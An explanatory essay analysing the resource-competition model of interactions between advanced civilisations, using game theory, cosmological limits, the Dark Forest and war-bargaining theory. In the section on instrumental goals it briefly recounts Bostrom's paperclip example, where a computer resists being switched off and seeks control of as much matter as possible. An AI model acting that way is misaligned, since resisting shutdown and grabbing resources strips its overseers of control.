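# Competition over scarce resources as a model of how advanced civilisations would interact

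## What the model claims and what it assumes

The resource-competition model is the view that rivalry over finite resources is the best default prediction of how advanced civilisations would behave toward one another. "Advanced" here means able to act across the distances between stars, by sending ships, machines or weapons. The argument, familiar from ecology and human history, is that matter and energy run out and everyone wants more of them, so neighbours will race for unclaimed territory, seize what others hold, or go to war. Novelists and physicists have both argued this way, mostly about extraterrestrial life, but the argument would also apply to humanity's distant descendants if they settled different stars and developed separately.

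Much of this writing is meant to answer the Fermi paradox. The galaxy contains so many planets that one would expect other technological civilisations to have arisen, and some to have spread or become visible by now. Yet nobody has found any sign of one.

That silence also means there is no case of contact to check the model against. The case for the model therefore depends heavily on its assumptions, most of which are missing from the short version of the argument.

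### Five premises

Written out in full, the argument needs all of the following.

1. Usable resources are finite. There is only so much matter and energy that a civilisation can ever reach and put to work.
2. Civilisations want more without limit. In a weaker version only some of them do, and those come to predominate because they spread further than the rest.
3. The resources are rival, meaning that one civilisation's use denies them to others. Energy is rival, because a joule that one civilisation spends is gone for everybody. Knowledge is not, because any number of civilisations can use the same theorem.
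4. No enforceable agreement divides the resources. Either nobody has made one, or nobody can punish a civilisation that breaks it.
5. Civilisations come within reach of one another, so that at least two of them could take the same thing.

Any of these premises could be false while the others were true. People usually cite the first, that resources are finite, but it gives little reason on its own to expect competition. The Earth's atmosphere holds a finite amount of oxygen, and nobody competes to breathe it, because everyone together wants far less than there is. Finite resources become scarce only when wants are large enough, so the model depends heavily on the second premise. The weaker version of that premise is easier to defend, since it allows most civilisations to be content with what they have.

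### Scarcity, competition, waste and violence

People draw four conclusions from these premises, often without separating them. They conclude that resources are scarce, that civilisations compete for them, that the competition wastes much of the prize, and that it turns violent. A small example shows the difference between these conclusions. Two civilisations live on either side of an unclaimed asteroid belt that holds 100 units of metal, and each wants 80. The metal is scarce whatever they do next, because together they want 160 units.

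Scarcity doesn't always lead to competition. If both civilisations accept a line down the middle and each mines its 50 units, neither has all it wants, but neither tries to enlarge its share. Competition doesn't always cause waste either. If they agree to bid for the whole belt, and the higher bidder gives the other the goods it bid, they may compete fiercely, but the goods only change hands and nothing is destroyed.

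Without the line or the auction, each side may use 40 units of metal to build a fleet of fast mining ships, hoping to get there first. The fleets arrive together and take 50 units each. The two sides have used 80 units on ships whose only purpose was to beat the other side's ships, but neither has fired a shot. Violence would require a further decision, by one side or both, to destroy the other's fleet or the other civilisation itself.

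Scarcity requires only finite resources and large wants. Competition also requires the resources to be rival and within reach of both sides, and waste becomes likely when no agreement restrains the two sides. The five premises are not enough for violence, which also requires at least one side to have a reason to think that attacking would serve it better than racing, threatening or striking a deal.

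A civilisation might attack even without scarcity, merely because it fears that the other will strike first. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) works out when a civilisation should strike another that it has detected. Its agents want to survive or to destroy other agents' capacity to do harm, and there is no stock of resources for them to divide.

### The example as a game

Game theorists describe such situations by listing the players, their choices, and each player's payoff for every combination of choices. In the belt example, each civilisation can hold to the middle line or race. If one races while the other holds, the racer spends 40 units on ships and takes all 100, for a net gain of 60. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

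| | B holds to the line | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds to the line** | 50, 50 | 0, 60 |
| **A races** | 60, 0 | 10, 10 |

If B holds, A gets 60 by racing and 50 by holding. If B races, A gets 10 by racing and nothing by holding. Racing is better for A either way. B can reason the same way, so both race and get 10 each, when they could have had 50 each by holding.

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from a story in which a prosecutor offers a deal to two prisoners in separate cells. Whatever the other does, each does better by confessing, but both would do better if both kept silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by the order of four payoffs. Defecting alone gives the highest payoff, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection and cooperating alone. In the belt, those payoffs are 60, 50, 10 and 0. Mutual racing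 is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own alone.

A game's equilibrium may not predict how people actually play. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a game of this kind 100 times in a row, and the players did not always defect. John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, replied that this did not show defection to be irrational in a game played only once.

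The table is about as favourable to the resource-competition model as a simple example can be, but small changes to it can make holding the better choice, even with the same 100 units of metal in the belt. If a fleet costs 60 units instead of 40, a lone racer nets 40, less than the 50 it would have had by holding, and two racers lose 10 each, so holding is better whatever the other side does. The same is true if fleets still cost 40 units but a third party fines every racer more than 10.

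Rivalry over a fixed stock is usually not zero-sum, though writers often call it that. In a constant-sum game the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, so one side's gain is the other's loss. A zero-sum game is one where that total is zero, such as rock-paper-scissors, where the winner gets 1 and the loser −1. The belt game is neither, because the payoffs in its four cells add up to 100, 60, 60 and 20. It would be constant-sum if ships cost nothing, and then both sides could race and still get 50 each.

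A struggle for resources cannot be zero-sum and also ruin both sides, because the total payoff in a constant-sum game never changes. If the contest can waste the prize, the rivals share at least one interest, which is to avoid the waste.

A second reason a fixed stock need not produce a constant-sum game is that payoffs represent the players' preferences, which depend on more than the size of the prize. Nachbar (2023), in *Game Theory Basics I*, a set of university lecture notes, warns that equating a player's payoff with its winnings is a substantive assumption, which excludes altruism, envy, risk aversion and any concern for how the game was played. A civilisation that needs 30 units of metal to survive, and would merely enjoy the rest, may much prefer a safe 50 to an even chance of 100 or nothing. If its rival has the same preference, both gain by dividing the belt, even though the amount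 of metal in it is fixed.

### What a baseline is for

A baseline is the prediction someone starts with before learning anything specific about a case, and then adjusts as evidence comes in. It can be useful even if it is wrong quite often. For example, a reasonable baseline for a weather forecaster is that tomorrow will be like today. This prediction takes no effort and is right more often than a guess, and a forecasting method that can't do better isn't worth using.

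The resource-competition model would be a poor starting point if its premises usually failed in the situations it is supposed to cover, for instance because civilisations hardly ever came within reach of each other. A less obvious problem would arise if the premises held but the conclusion people care about, usually war, depended on a further, unstated assumption. It would then be better to start from that assumption. A competing account might also predict as much with fewer assumptions.

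The worst version of the model would be one that fitted every possible observation, because it would predict nothing. This would happen if war counted as rivalry, peace as deterrence between rivals, and an empty sky as rivals in hiding.

### Liu, Kent and Borisenko

The best-known statement of the model comes from a novel, Liu Cixin's *The Dark Forest*, which appeared in Chinese in 2008. In the prologue (Liu, 2015), an astrophysicist urges a younger colleague to found a "cosmic sociology" on axioms, as Euclid did with geometry. She argues that, from far enough away, a civilisation's internal complexity can be ignored and the civilisation treated as a point. Her first axiom is that survival is a civilisation's primary need. Her second is that civilisations keep growing and expanding while "the total matter in the universe remains constant".

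The magazine Discover took these to mean that each civilisation has to compete with others for limited resources as it expands. That reading depends on three more, unstated premises, which are that matter used by one civilisation is unavailable to the others, that the civilisations can reach the same matter, and that nothing enforces a division of it. Liu's astrophysicist says that the theory also needs "chains of suspicion", in which neither side can be sure what the other intends or what the other believes about its own intentions, and a "technological explosion", by which a weak civilisation may suddenly become dangerous. The novel's conclusion is that a civilisation should stay hidden and destroy any other that it finds.

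Ou (2026), in *Dark Forest Theory*, formalised this derivation and proved by counterexample that the two axioms alone do not yield the conclusion. Lasting peace is possible under both axioms if civilisations can verify each other's intentions, if someone enforces treaties, if defence is much stronger than attack, or if the two sides deal with each other often and without long delays.

To recover the novel's conclusion, Ou has to add premises about mistrust, the absence of any authority, slow communication, sudden technological growth and the advantage of striking first. Even then, striking is the safer choice only when strikes usually succeed. The proofs never use the axiom about constant matter. Ou keeps it only informally, on the ground that competition for resources plausibly makes other civilisations more threatening. The dark forest is therefore a clear case of the hidden-assumption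 problem, and it lends little support to the view that scarcity drives conflict between civilisations.

The physicist Adrian Kent offers a firmer basis for the model in *Too Damned Quiet?* (2011). He concedes that most ideas about aliens are invention, but thinks Earth's evolutionary history is at least a plausible source of conjectures. All living things have presumably evolved to compete for resources that were not always plentiful, so his best guess is that any species controlling significant resources still has a strong urge to survive and reproduce. An inhabited planet is itself worth competing for, since an advanced visitor might re-engineer its whole ecosystem for its own purposes, and the visitor and the inhabitants may also be rivals for other planets. If such contests happen often and the losers die out, most surviving species will be ones that no other species noticed.

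In Kent's model, rivalry leads mainly to concealment. Open war is hard to sustain because it exposes the conqueror. Distant observers who see a conspicuous planet go quiet can infer that somebody has taken it. Kent expects a mixture of predators, watchers and species that stay put.

Kent's argument gives the resource-competition model some support. It concerns what civilisations want, but an urge to multiply is weaker than an unlimited want. Kent ends by asking whether humans might evolve a way of living almost indefinitely on the resources of a single solar system, and allows that cooperation may prove to be the better survival strategy. Kent also asks only whether the hypothesis belongs among the contenders, given that no other explanation of the silence is clearly more compelling, which is a lower standard than a baseline model has to meet.

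The most direct reply is *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (Borisenko, November 2026). Borisenko agrees that scarcity explains much of the hostility among species on Earth, but denies that scarcity would explain relations between civilisations around different stars. Interstellar transport is so expensive, Borisenko argues, that neither bringing materials home nor ruling another planet is likely to be worthwhile. Distant civilisations therefore share no accessible resource to fight over, and Borisenko expects nearly all of them to cooperate. Kent had already answered the objection that conquest would not be worth the trouble by arguing that advanced technology makes it easy, perhaps easy enough for a few individuals to do for amusement.

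Who is right depends partly on what the resources are for. Carrying metal home across several light years does look unprofitable. But settlers who use the metal where they find it pay for the crossing once and ship nothing back, and Borisenko's own account includes settlers. In that account, a civilisation founds a new settlement roughly every 100,000 years, when another star drifts to within about 3.2 light years, and settlement spreads through the galaxy in about a billion years. During that time, two civilisations will presumably come within range of the same empty planet. Borisenko holds that expansion stops before then, or at least before the planets run out, because at some level between 1% and 99% of habitable planets a further settlement no longer brings an economic return. That may be so, but it is a claim about how much civilisations want, and the cost of shipping cargo between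 stars cannot establish it.

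## Physical limits: would resources still be scarce?

Borisenko expects settlement to stop once settling another planet no longer brings a return. Whether it would stop depends on how much a civilisation wants and how much it can get. Physics limits how fast a civilisation's territory can grow and how much of the universe it can ever reach. These limits are relevant to the first two premises of the resource-competition model, that resources are finite and wants are unlimited.

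### Growth outruns expansion

Suppose a civilisation expands in every direction at a constant speed v, through space where matter is equally dense everywhere. After t years it fills a sphere of volume (4/3)πv³t³ and is adding 4πv³t² a year. Its annual growth rate is the second figure divided by the first, or 3/t. The territory therefore grows by 10% a year in year 30, 1% in year 300 and 0.1% in year 3,000.

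Faster ships do not raise the percentage rate at which the civilisation's territory grows. Doubling their speed multiplies both the territory it holds at any date and the territory it adds each year by eight.

Demand that grows by a fixed percentage every year must eventually overtake any such expansion. A large surplus at the start only delays the shortage. For example, if a civilisation's energy use rises by 1% a year, it will use about 21,000 times as much in year 2,000 as in year 1,000, while its territory will have grown only eightfold.

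In a real galaxy the shortage would come sooner. The Milky Way is a disc, so once the sphere is wider than the disc is thick, the civilisation can expand in only two dimensions and the rate falls to 2/t. Vallstrom (2024), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, attributes the limit to crowding, since every settlement takes up room. If settlements lay along a line, each would on average have only one offspring that found an empty place, however many it sent out.

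The civilisation could instead grow by doing more with the same energy. Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date* puts the remaining gains in efficiency at perhaps a factor of two, which would sustain growth of 1% a year for about 70 years. That estimate seems too low for a civilisation with much better technology than ours, but even a millionfold gain would sustain that growth for only about 1,400 years.

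*The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (Haqq-Misra and Baum, 2009) cites two earlier papers on this idea. Sebastian von Hoerner wrote about population growth and interstellar expansion in 1975, and Colin McInnes called the limit a "light cage" in 2002.

A civilisation that wants 1% more resources every year will therefore run short even if it is alone in the universe. But no civilisation can keep getting 1% more for long. One that has been expanding for a million years can be adding at most 0.0003% a year, so it has either stopped wanting steady growth or has wants it cannot meet. The limit on growth is the same in both cases, but only unmet wants support the model.

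### How much is within reach

The expansion of space is accelerating, so a ship or signal that leaves today can never reach the most distant galaxies. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculates that humanity can now affect only a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years. The sphere contains less than 5% of the galaxies that astronomers can currently observe, and that share is shrinking. Ord's figures assume the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion keeps accelerating, and he notes that some evidence casts doubt on it. If the model holds, the first premise, that the stock of resources is finite, is true.

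The stock of resources is also enormous. *A Map of the Universe* (Gott et al.) estimates that our radio signals will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars. That is roughly 250 billion stars for every person alive, or about as many as the Milky Way contains. This stock is finite, but it would not be scarce for a civilisation with anything like present human wants.

Resources would soon become scarce if their use grew exponentially. A civilisation that used the whole output of one star, and raised its use by 1% a year, would need all 2 × 10²¹ stars after about 4,900 years. By then its ships would have travelled at most 4,900 light years, a small part of the way across one galaxy. The speed of travel would therefore limit its resources long before the size of the universe did.

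*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) calculates how far probes could get at three launch speeds. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) estimates the mass within those distances.

| Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Farthest reach, in billions of light years | Galaxies within reach | Mass of their stars, in kilograms |
|---|---|---|---|
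| 50% | 4.0 | 116 million | 5.2 × 10⁴⁸ |
| 80% | 7.6 | 762 million | 3.5 × 10⁴⁹ |
| 99% | 13.3 | 4.13 billion | 1.9 × 10⁵⁰ |

Stars make up less than 1% of the mass in these regions. Most of the rest is dark matter and thin gas. A civilisation that could use all the mass would have about 120 times as much to work with as one that could use only the stars.

Claiming the stock might take very few resources. In Armstrong and Sandberg's scheme, machines take Mercury apart over 31 years and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. The collectors power launchers that fire at least two probes at every reachable galaxy, and 40 at the highest speed, because dust will destroy some on the way. Each probe carries a 30-gram machine that can copy itself using local material. On arrival, the machine builds solar collectors and sends probes to the other stars in that galaxy. The most energy-intensive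 version of the scheme needs about six hours of the Sun's output.

The scheme depends on technology that nobody has, and its energy needs and range vary a lot with the assumptions. If the self-copying machine weighs 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, the most energy-intensive launch takes 11,400 years of sunlight. Armstrong and Sandberg think their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency are the most vulnerable. With ten times as many large dust particles, it would be hard to get beyond the Local Group, the few dozen galaxies that gravity holds together with our own.

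Even so, 11,400 years is short by astronomical standards. If the scheme is even roughly right, civilisations could still want the same distant matter despite the difficulty of interstellar travel, provided they used it where they found it. They might also bring some of it home. *A Look at Dark Energy & Long-Term Survival*, published on Centauri Dreams, describes a calculation by the physicist Dan Hooper in which a civilisation travelling at up to 10% of light speed collects stars from about 160 million light years around before the expansion of space carries them out of reach. Nobody has seen engineering on that scale. If it happened, stars taken by one civilisation would be unavailable to others, as with scarce resources on Earth.

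The expansion will also eventually prevent civilisations in different groups of galaxies from racing or fighting, because each group will be cut off from all the others. Ord estimates that this will happen in about 150 billion years.

### Almost any goal makes resources useful

A civilisation might still have no use for a billion galaxies. The usual argument that it would have a use for them comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who were writing about artificial intelligence. They distinguished final goals, which an agent values for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help it achieve other goals. Final goals may differ enormously, but a few instrumental goals help with nearly all of them.

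Lane's *Self-Preservation and Information* applies the argument to extraterrestrial civilisations. Nobody can know what such a civilisation ultimately values, but it can't pursue any goal after being destroyed, and it can usually pursue its goals further with more resources. Lane repeats Bostrom's example of a computer whose goal of making paper clips sounds harmless but could lead it to resist being switched off and to seek control of as much matter as possible.

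Sandberg and colleagues similarly argue that more resources let a civilisation support more happy minds if it values happiness, or more computing and storage if it values knowledge. They note, however, that a civilisation that values knowledge shared among all its members gains little from settlements too far away to communicate with. It therefore has much less reason to expand beyond its own supercluster, the large group of galaxies around it.

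The argument shows that more resources would be useful, but not that they would be worth acquiring. Lane observes that animals amass resources when they expect to gain more than they would probably lose, and argues that the gain usually would not be enough for an advanced civilisation. Fusion or solar power would meet its energy needs, recycling and mining near its own star would supply its materials, and its population would be stable. It would want information from other stars, but information is easy to send home, and one civilisation can use it without leaving less for others. Lane's civilisations may still attack one another, but out of fear rather than for resources.

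So the premise that resources are useful for almost anything can lead to unlimited expansion or to a civilisation that sends out probes and mostly stays at home, depending on whether wants level off.

### Would one exception be enough?

There are several reasons to think that civilisations' demand for resources would level off. Armstrong and Sandberg object that all such reasons assume every civilisation has the same motives. Even if most members of each civilisation were content, smaller groups could launch their own probes as energy became plentiful, and some would want to. Armstrong and Sandberg mention utilitarians who want to spread value across the universe, space enthusiasts, certain religious groups, and criminals or oppressed minorities looking for somewhere to hide.

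The chance of an exception rises quickly with the number of civilisations. Suppose each has a 1% chance of producing a group that expands without limit, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such group is 63% among 100 civilisations and close to 100% among 1,000.

How much an exception weakens the reply depends on what the reply was meant to explain. If it was meant to explain why nobody has seen any aliens, a single expanding civilisation that started early enough and close enough defeats it. One insatiable civilisation is also enough to create scarcity, but not rivalry, because a race for unclaimed matter requires a second claimant. If one neighbour in the earlier asteroid belt example wants only 20 of the 100 units of metal and the other wants all of them, the metal is scarce, because together they want 120. But the modest neighbour has no reason to race for the other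 80.

The second claimant need not be greedy, however. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a civilisation with no use for distant galaxies might still claim them to stop anyone else from using them against it. Claiming them takes few resources, so even a small risk would justify it. Others would reason the same way, and civilisations that would all have been happy to leave the universe empty might fill it with "police probes". For a civilisation with limited wants, a rival merely suspected of having unlimited wants could therefore matter as much as one that really had them. Distrust would drive a race to control resources that nobody intended to consume.

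Vallstrom argues that the desire for more resources fades, even if it never quite ends. Studies of people find that well-being rises roughly with the logarithm of income, and that in rich countries further material resources add very little to it. On a logarithmic scale every doubling adds the same benefit, so going from one galaxy to two brings no more benefit than going from one star to two. Vallstrom concludes that there may be no incentive to colonise whole galaxies, and that surplus resources are better given away or traded in return for later help.

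A logarithm has no upper limit, though, so a civilisation with such preferences would always gain something from more resources. If Armstrong and Sandberg are right about how few resources the probes need, even a small gain would justify sending them. The evidence also concerns individual people, whereas a civilisation could use new resources to create more individuals instead of enriching the existing ones. Each new individual would benefit most from the first resources they received, so diminishing returns would restrain the civilisation only if its population did not keep growing.

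Lane and Vallstrom both expect that the population won't keep growing. Lane points out that longer-lived animals tend to reproduce more slowly, and expects the same of a civilisation that has conquered ageing. Vallstrom points to falling human fertility, since the number of births worldwide peaked in 2012 and projections show the population shrinking within a few generations. But even one group that kept growing would be a serious problem for this argument. If a group starts as 1% of the population and grows by 1% a year while the rest stays constant, it will outnumber everybody else in about 460 years. The light cage, the limit that the speed of light places on expansion, would eventually stop its growth, but by then the group would hold most of the territory.

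The sustainability solution, which Haqq-Misra and Baum proposed as an answer to the Fermi paradox, looks like the reply least vulnerable to exceptions because it concerns what a civilisation can sustain, regardless of what it wants. When people on Earth use resources faster than nature produces them, they must eventually slow down or collapse. Haqq-Misra and Baum cite Easter Island, where resource depletion probably contributed to a large fall in population, and the !Kung San of the Kalahari, whose numbers did not grow exponentially. If alien civilisations face the same constraint, any exceptions that keep growing exponentially will also collapse, and the survivors will be those that grew slowly.

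A civilisation does not need steady exponential growth to fill a galaxy, though the 3/t calculation shows that such growth is impossible in the long run. Haqq-Misra and Baum quote an earlier calculation in which a frontier moves outwards at 10% of light speed and crosses most of the Milky Way within 650,000 years. They treat this as an example of exponential growth, but the territory behind a frontier moving at constant speed grows only as the cube of time. After the first few centuries, it grows by less than 1% a year.

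They also accept that a civilisation might grow quickly at first, slow down in time to avoid collapse, and keep its ability to colonise. If one had done so, the sustainability solution would not explain the silence. They reply that the silence itself suggests none has. That may be a fair inference, but the silence cannot also count as evidence that growth is unsustainable, since it would be the same if there were no other civilisations.

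*The Grass of the Universe* (2024) infers from the solution that any civilisation that lasts would probably keep its economy in a steady state or let it shrink. Whether this would end unlimited wants depends on how long the civilisation hopes to last. Using the same amount of energy every year for ever takes an infinite amount in total. Krauss and Starkman concluded in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that no civilisation can last for ever in a universe like ours, where the expansion keeps accelerating, but each extra store of fuel would still let one last longer. A frugal civilisation that plans very far ahead could therefore want its neighbour's star as much as a wasteful one does.

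### Saving energy for a colder universe

A patient civilisation would also care about when it used its energy. According to the aestivation hypothesis of Sandberg and colleagues, advanced civilisations have already claimed their territory and shut down until the universe is colder, as an aestivating animal sleeps through a hot season.

Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. A computer can avoid most erasures by working in reversible steps, but correcting its errors eventually requires some. The cosmic background radiation is now at about 3 kelvin, so one joule is enough for at most about 3.5 × 10²² erasures. The radiation cools as space expands, and after about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a minimum of roughly 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. One joule will then be enough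 for about 10³⁰ times as many erasures. At that temperature, the mass of the Earth, converted to energy, could power more computation than the entire observable universe could today.

If this is right, a civilisation with modest aims has little reason to take matter from others, because waiting would add far more to the value of its own stock than conquest could. War would also waste a lot of energy, since energy spent on fighting now would have been worth vastly more later. Sandberg and colleagues think fighting would be rational only if it prevented larger losses. Two mature civilisations that met would probably have similar resources, and could fight, keep a border or merge. Either could threaten to destroy its own stores if invaded, leaving the invader with nothing.

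A sleeping civilisation would still need to guard its stores, because latecomers might take everything before it woke. Sandberg and colleagues therefore expect it to leave machines on watch, perhaps with orders to stop younger civilisations from sending out self-copying probes. This is also their answer to the problem of exceptions, since waiting civilisations could restrain the exceptions. It works only if a civilisation can defend its territory, which they say is hard to judge. They also allow for one kind of hostility unrelated to using resources, in which a civilisation devoted to reducing suffering might want to destroy the stores of another that planned to create a great deal of suffering.

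Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that the main calculation is wrong because it assumes that the waste heat from erasing information has to go into the background radiation. The universe is full of objects at different temperatures, and a civilisation can use those instead. An engine running between a hot object and a cooler one produces work, and that work can clear the computer's memory by moving the disorder into the cooler object, until the two reach the same temperature. The number of erasures depends on the initial temperature difference between the objects, not on the temperature of deep space.

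A civilisation that computes in this way loses nothing by starting now. Waiting helps only after it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every temperature difference within it. Even then, it could trap some of the background radiation in a container, let the rest of the universe cool, and exploit the difference. The container needs only ordinary matter, so even burnt-out matter is worth having. Bennett and colleagues conclude that the cooling of the universe is another reason to seize as much of it as possible.

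Their correction gives civilisations more reason to compete. In the original hypothesis, a civilisation could keep a small store and wait for it to become more valuable. In the corrected version, it has to take everything before waiting brings that gain. Both versions give it a reason to avoid waste, because heat that escapes into the background today is lost for good, and a war would presumably release a lot of it. Bennett and colleagues add that a more realistic model of the universe might remove any incentive to wait.

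### How value rises with resources

Most of these arguments depend on how much a civilisation gains from each additional unit of resources. Suppose two equally strong civilisations can either divide the belt's 100 units of metal equally or fight over them. Fighting destroys 20 units, and each side has an even chance of winning the remaining 80 or getting nothing. The table compares the two choices for civilisations with different goals.

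| How value depends on metal | Value of a safe 50 units | Expected value of fighting |
|---|---|---|
| Levels off (square root of the amount) | 7.1 | 4.5 |
| Rises in proportion (the amount itself) | 50 | 40 |
| Rises faster than the amount (its square) | 2,500 | 3,200 |
| All or nothing (1 for 60 units or more, otherwise 0) | 0 | 0.5 |

When the value of extra resources levels off, a safe half of the belt is clearly better than fighting, as it was for the civilisation that needed only 30 units to survive. Even when value rises in proportion to resources, dividing the belt is better because fighting destroys part of it. Unlimited demand for resources is therefore not enough to make war attractive.

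Fighting is better in the third row, where each unit is worth more than the one before. Sandberg and colleagues allow that value may rise faster than resources, though they don't say for which goals. One such goal might be connections among a civilisation's members, because doubling the membership roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Distance would limit these connections. They calculate that a message would take 326 million years to cross a civilisation the size of a supercluster, and sufficiently distant settlements will eventually lose touch. Such goals seem more likely to cause conflict between neighbours than between civilisations in distant galaxies.

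The last row shows that limited wants do not guarantee peace. Each civilisation needs 60 units to survive and has no use for more, so an equal division kills both. A civilisation with limited wants is easy to satisfy when resources are plentiful, but it may take desperate risks if its share falls slightly below what it needs.

Even in the last two rows, both sides could do better than fight. If they tossed a coin for the whole belt, the winner would get 100 units instead of 80, and the expected value for a civilisation in the third row would be 5,000. In the last row, the coin toss offers the same chance of survival as war, without the destruction. But the loser would have to accept getting nothing, and might prefer to fight.

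## Game theory: when rivals divide a prize instead of fighting for it

Tossing a coin for the whole asteroid belt would give both civilisations better prospects than fighting over it, provided the loser accepted the result. Political scientists face a similar puzzle about states. Wars destroy things the two sides could have shared, so some division should exist that both would prefer to fighting, yet states still fight. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that most accounts of war do not solve this puzzle. They explain why a state might want something enough to fight for it, for example because it is scarce, but not why the two sides failed to agree on a division that would have spared both of them the losses of war.

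### The bargaining range

In Fearon's argument, two sides, A and B, dispute a prize that they can split in any proportion. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and B wins it otherwise. Whoever wins, A loses an amount a from the fighting and B loses an amount b, both measured as shares of the prize. On average, fighting is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B.

A prefers any peaceful share larger than p − a to war. B prefers any division that leaves it more than 1 − p − b, that is, gives A less than p + b. So both sides prefer any share for A between p − a and p + b to war. This interval, called the bargaining range, has width a + b, so it exists whenever war is costly.

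Suppose A has a 60% chance of winning a war for the belt's 100 units of metal, and each side would lose 10 units by fighting. A can then expect 50 units from a war (60 minus 10), and B can expect 30 (40 minus 10). Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 units is better for both than war. If A takes 60 and B takes 40, each is 10 units better off than it could expect to be after a war. The metal is still scarce, because both would like more than they have.

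Such a division can last without anyone to enforce it. If A attacks to get more than its 60 units, it can expect only 50, unless striking first greatly improves its odds. The resource-competition model assumes that no enforceable agreement divides the resources. The political theorist Kenneth Waltz similarly argued that wars occur because no higher authority prevents them. Fearon replied that the lack of an authority explains why states can fight, but not why they would choose a costly fight over a deal.

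This reasoning works less well for territory that nobody holds yet. In the earlier race for the belt, a civilisation that broke the agreement while the other kept it met no resistance. Fearon's argument therefore gives more reason to expect peace between civilisations that already hold their territory than restraint in claiming new territory.

Scarcity does affect the bargaining range, because a and b measure each side's losses from fighting relative to the value of the prize. If the belt held 1,000 units and each side still lost 10 units' worth of resources by fighting, the range would run from 590 to 610, which is 2% of the prize instead of 20%. Higher stakes narrow the range, leaving less room for misjudgement, but never close it completely.

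Fearon assumed that both sides would prefer a sure half to an even chance of all or nothing. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that the argument for dividing the prize does not need this assumption. Even civilisations that like to gamble would do better with a lottery that has the same odds as war but destroys nothing, such as a coin toss between evenly matched sides.

Fearon identified three possible reasons why rational rivals would still fight: they have private information and a motive to bluff, they can't trust each other to keep a deal, or the prize can't be divided. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare still gave much the same list in 2023. Fearon was writing about states, and distances of many light years would change how serious each problem is.

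### Bluffing across light years

A may not know where the bargaining range ends. Suppose it can make one take-it-or-leave-it demand and believes B's losses from a war would be either 10 units or 30. B will accept any demand up to 70 units if its losses would be 10, and up to 90 if they would be 30. A is therefore certain to get 70 if it demands 70, while a demand for 90 gets it either 90 or a war worth 50 to it. If A thinks there is a 75% chance that B's losses would be 30, demanding 90 is worth 80 on average, so A makes the larger demand and accepts a 25% risk of war.

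A can't find out how much a war would harm B by asking, because B gets a better offer by claiming that it is ready to fight, whether or not this is true. To be convincing, B has to do something that it would avoid if it were bluffing, such as mobilising an army. Fearon points out that such actions often create a real risk of war.

Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew more about how its army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its forces, and explaining the plan of attack would have spoiled it.

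Distance makes this problem worse. A question and its answer take a century to travel between civilisations 50 light years apart, and each sees the other as it was 50 years ago. Inspecting the other side's weapons would be harder still. Enemies usually learn about each other by fighting, and Powell cites Fearon's observation that both sides in a civil war tend to know each other's strength after a few years. But even one exchange of attacks between stars could take centuries.

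However, rivals that know nothing about each other can still reach a deal. If both put their chances of winning at 50%, they can agree on an equal split. Bargaining can fail when each side knows of strengths that the other can't see. If each is certain of victory, each expects 90 units from a war, and no division of 100 units can give both 90. Some strengths would be easy to see, though. A civilisation that surrounds its star with solar collectors changes the light that its neighbours receive, and a weak civilisation could hardly fake that.

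Better information does not always prevent war. Powell gives the example of Britain in 1939, which became readier to fight as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted. If uncertainty had been the only problem, Britain would have preferred to meet Hitler's demands once it knew what they were. Powell thinks such wars happen because no deal would last.

### Deals that will not last

A commitment problem exists when a deal would benefit both sides but one of them could not be trusted to keep it later. This can lead to pre-emptive attack, in which each side wants to strike before the other does, or to preventive war, in which a declining side attacks a rising one while it still can.

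To see how preventive war can be rational, suppose the belt yields 100 units of metal every year and a war would permanently reduce this to 80. A has a 30% chance of winning a war today, but its chance will soon rise to 80% and stay there. If B attacks now, it can expect 70% of 80 units, or 56 a year. If B waits, A could expect 64 units a year from a war, so it will insist on at least that much, leaving B with at most 36.

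A could promise to leave B 60 units a year for ever. Both would prefer this to an immediate war, from which A could expect only 24. But A would gain by breaking the promise once it was strong, and B knows this. Even giving B the whole belt until then would not make up for its lower income afterwards if B cared enough about the distant future. So B attacks. Fearon stresses that B fights to avoid the peace terms it would later have to accept, and need not expect A ever to attack.

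Powell worked out how large a shift in power has to be to cause war. Let d be the fraction of the prize that war destroys, and let Δ be the rise in A's chance of victory from one round of bargaining to the next. If both sides are patient enough, B attacks when Δ(1 − d) is greater than d. When war destroys a fifth of the prize, the rise has to be more than 25 percentage points, and in the example it is 50. If A's chance had risen only from 30% to 50%, B could have kept 60 units a year by waiting, so it would have had no reason to attack.

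Slow communication makes large shifts between rounds of bargaining more likely. If each round takes a century, the rivals could change as much between offers as humanity did over the past century, when it developed nuclear weapons and satellites.

But distance also protects the side that is growing stronger. When B sees A begin to rise, the news is already 50 years old, and even a weapon travelling at nearly the speed of light will need another 50 years to arrive. A fleet travelling at a tenth of that speed will need 500 years. A may have finished rising by the time B's attack arrives. Preventive war between stars therefore makes sense only if the rise takes longer than the combined travel time of the news and the attack. The sudden "technological explosion" in Liu's novel would usually be too fast to prevent, though a civilisation that feared one might attack long before there was any sign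 of it. If both sides have technology close to the limits of physics, such leaps should become rare.

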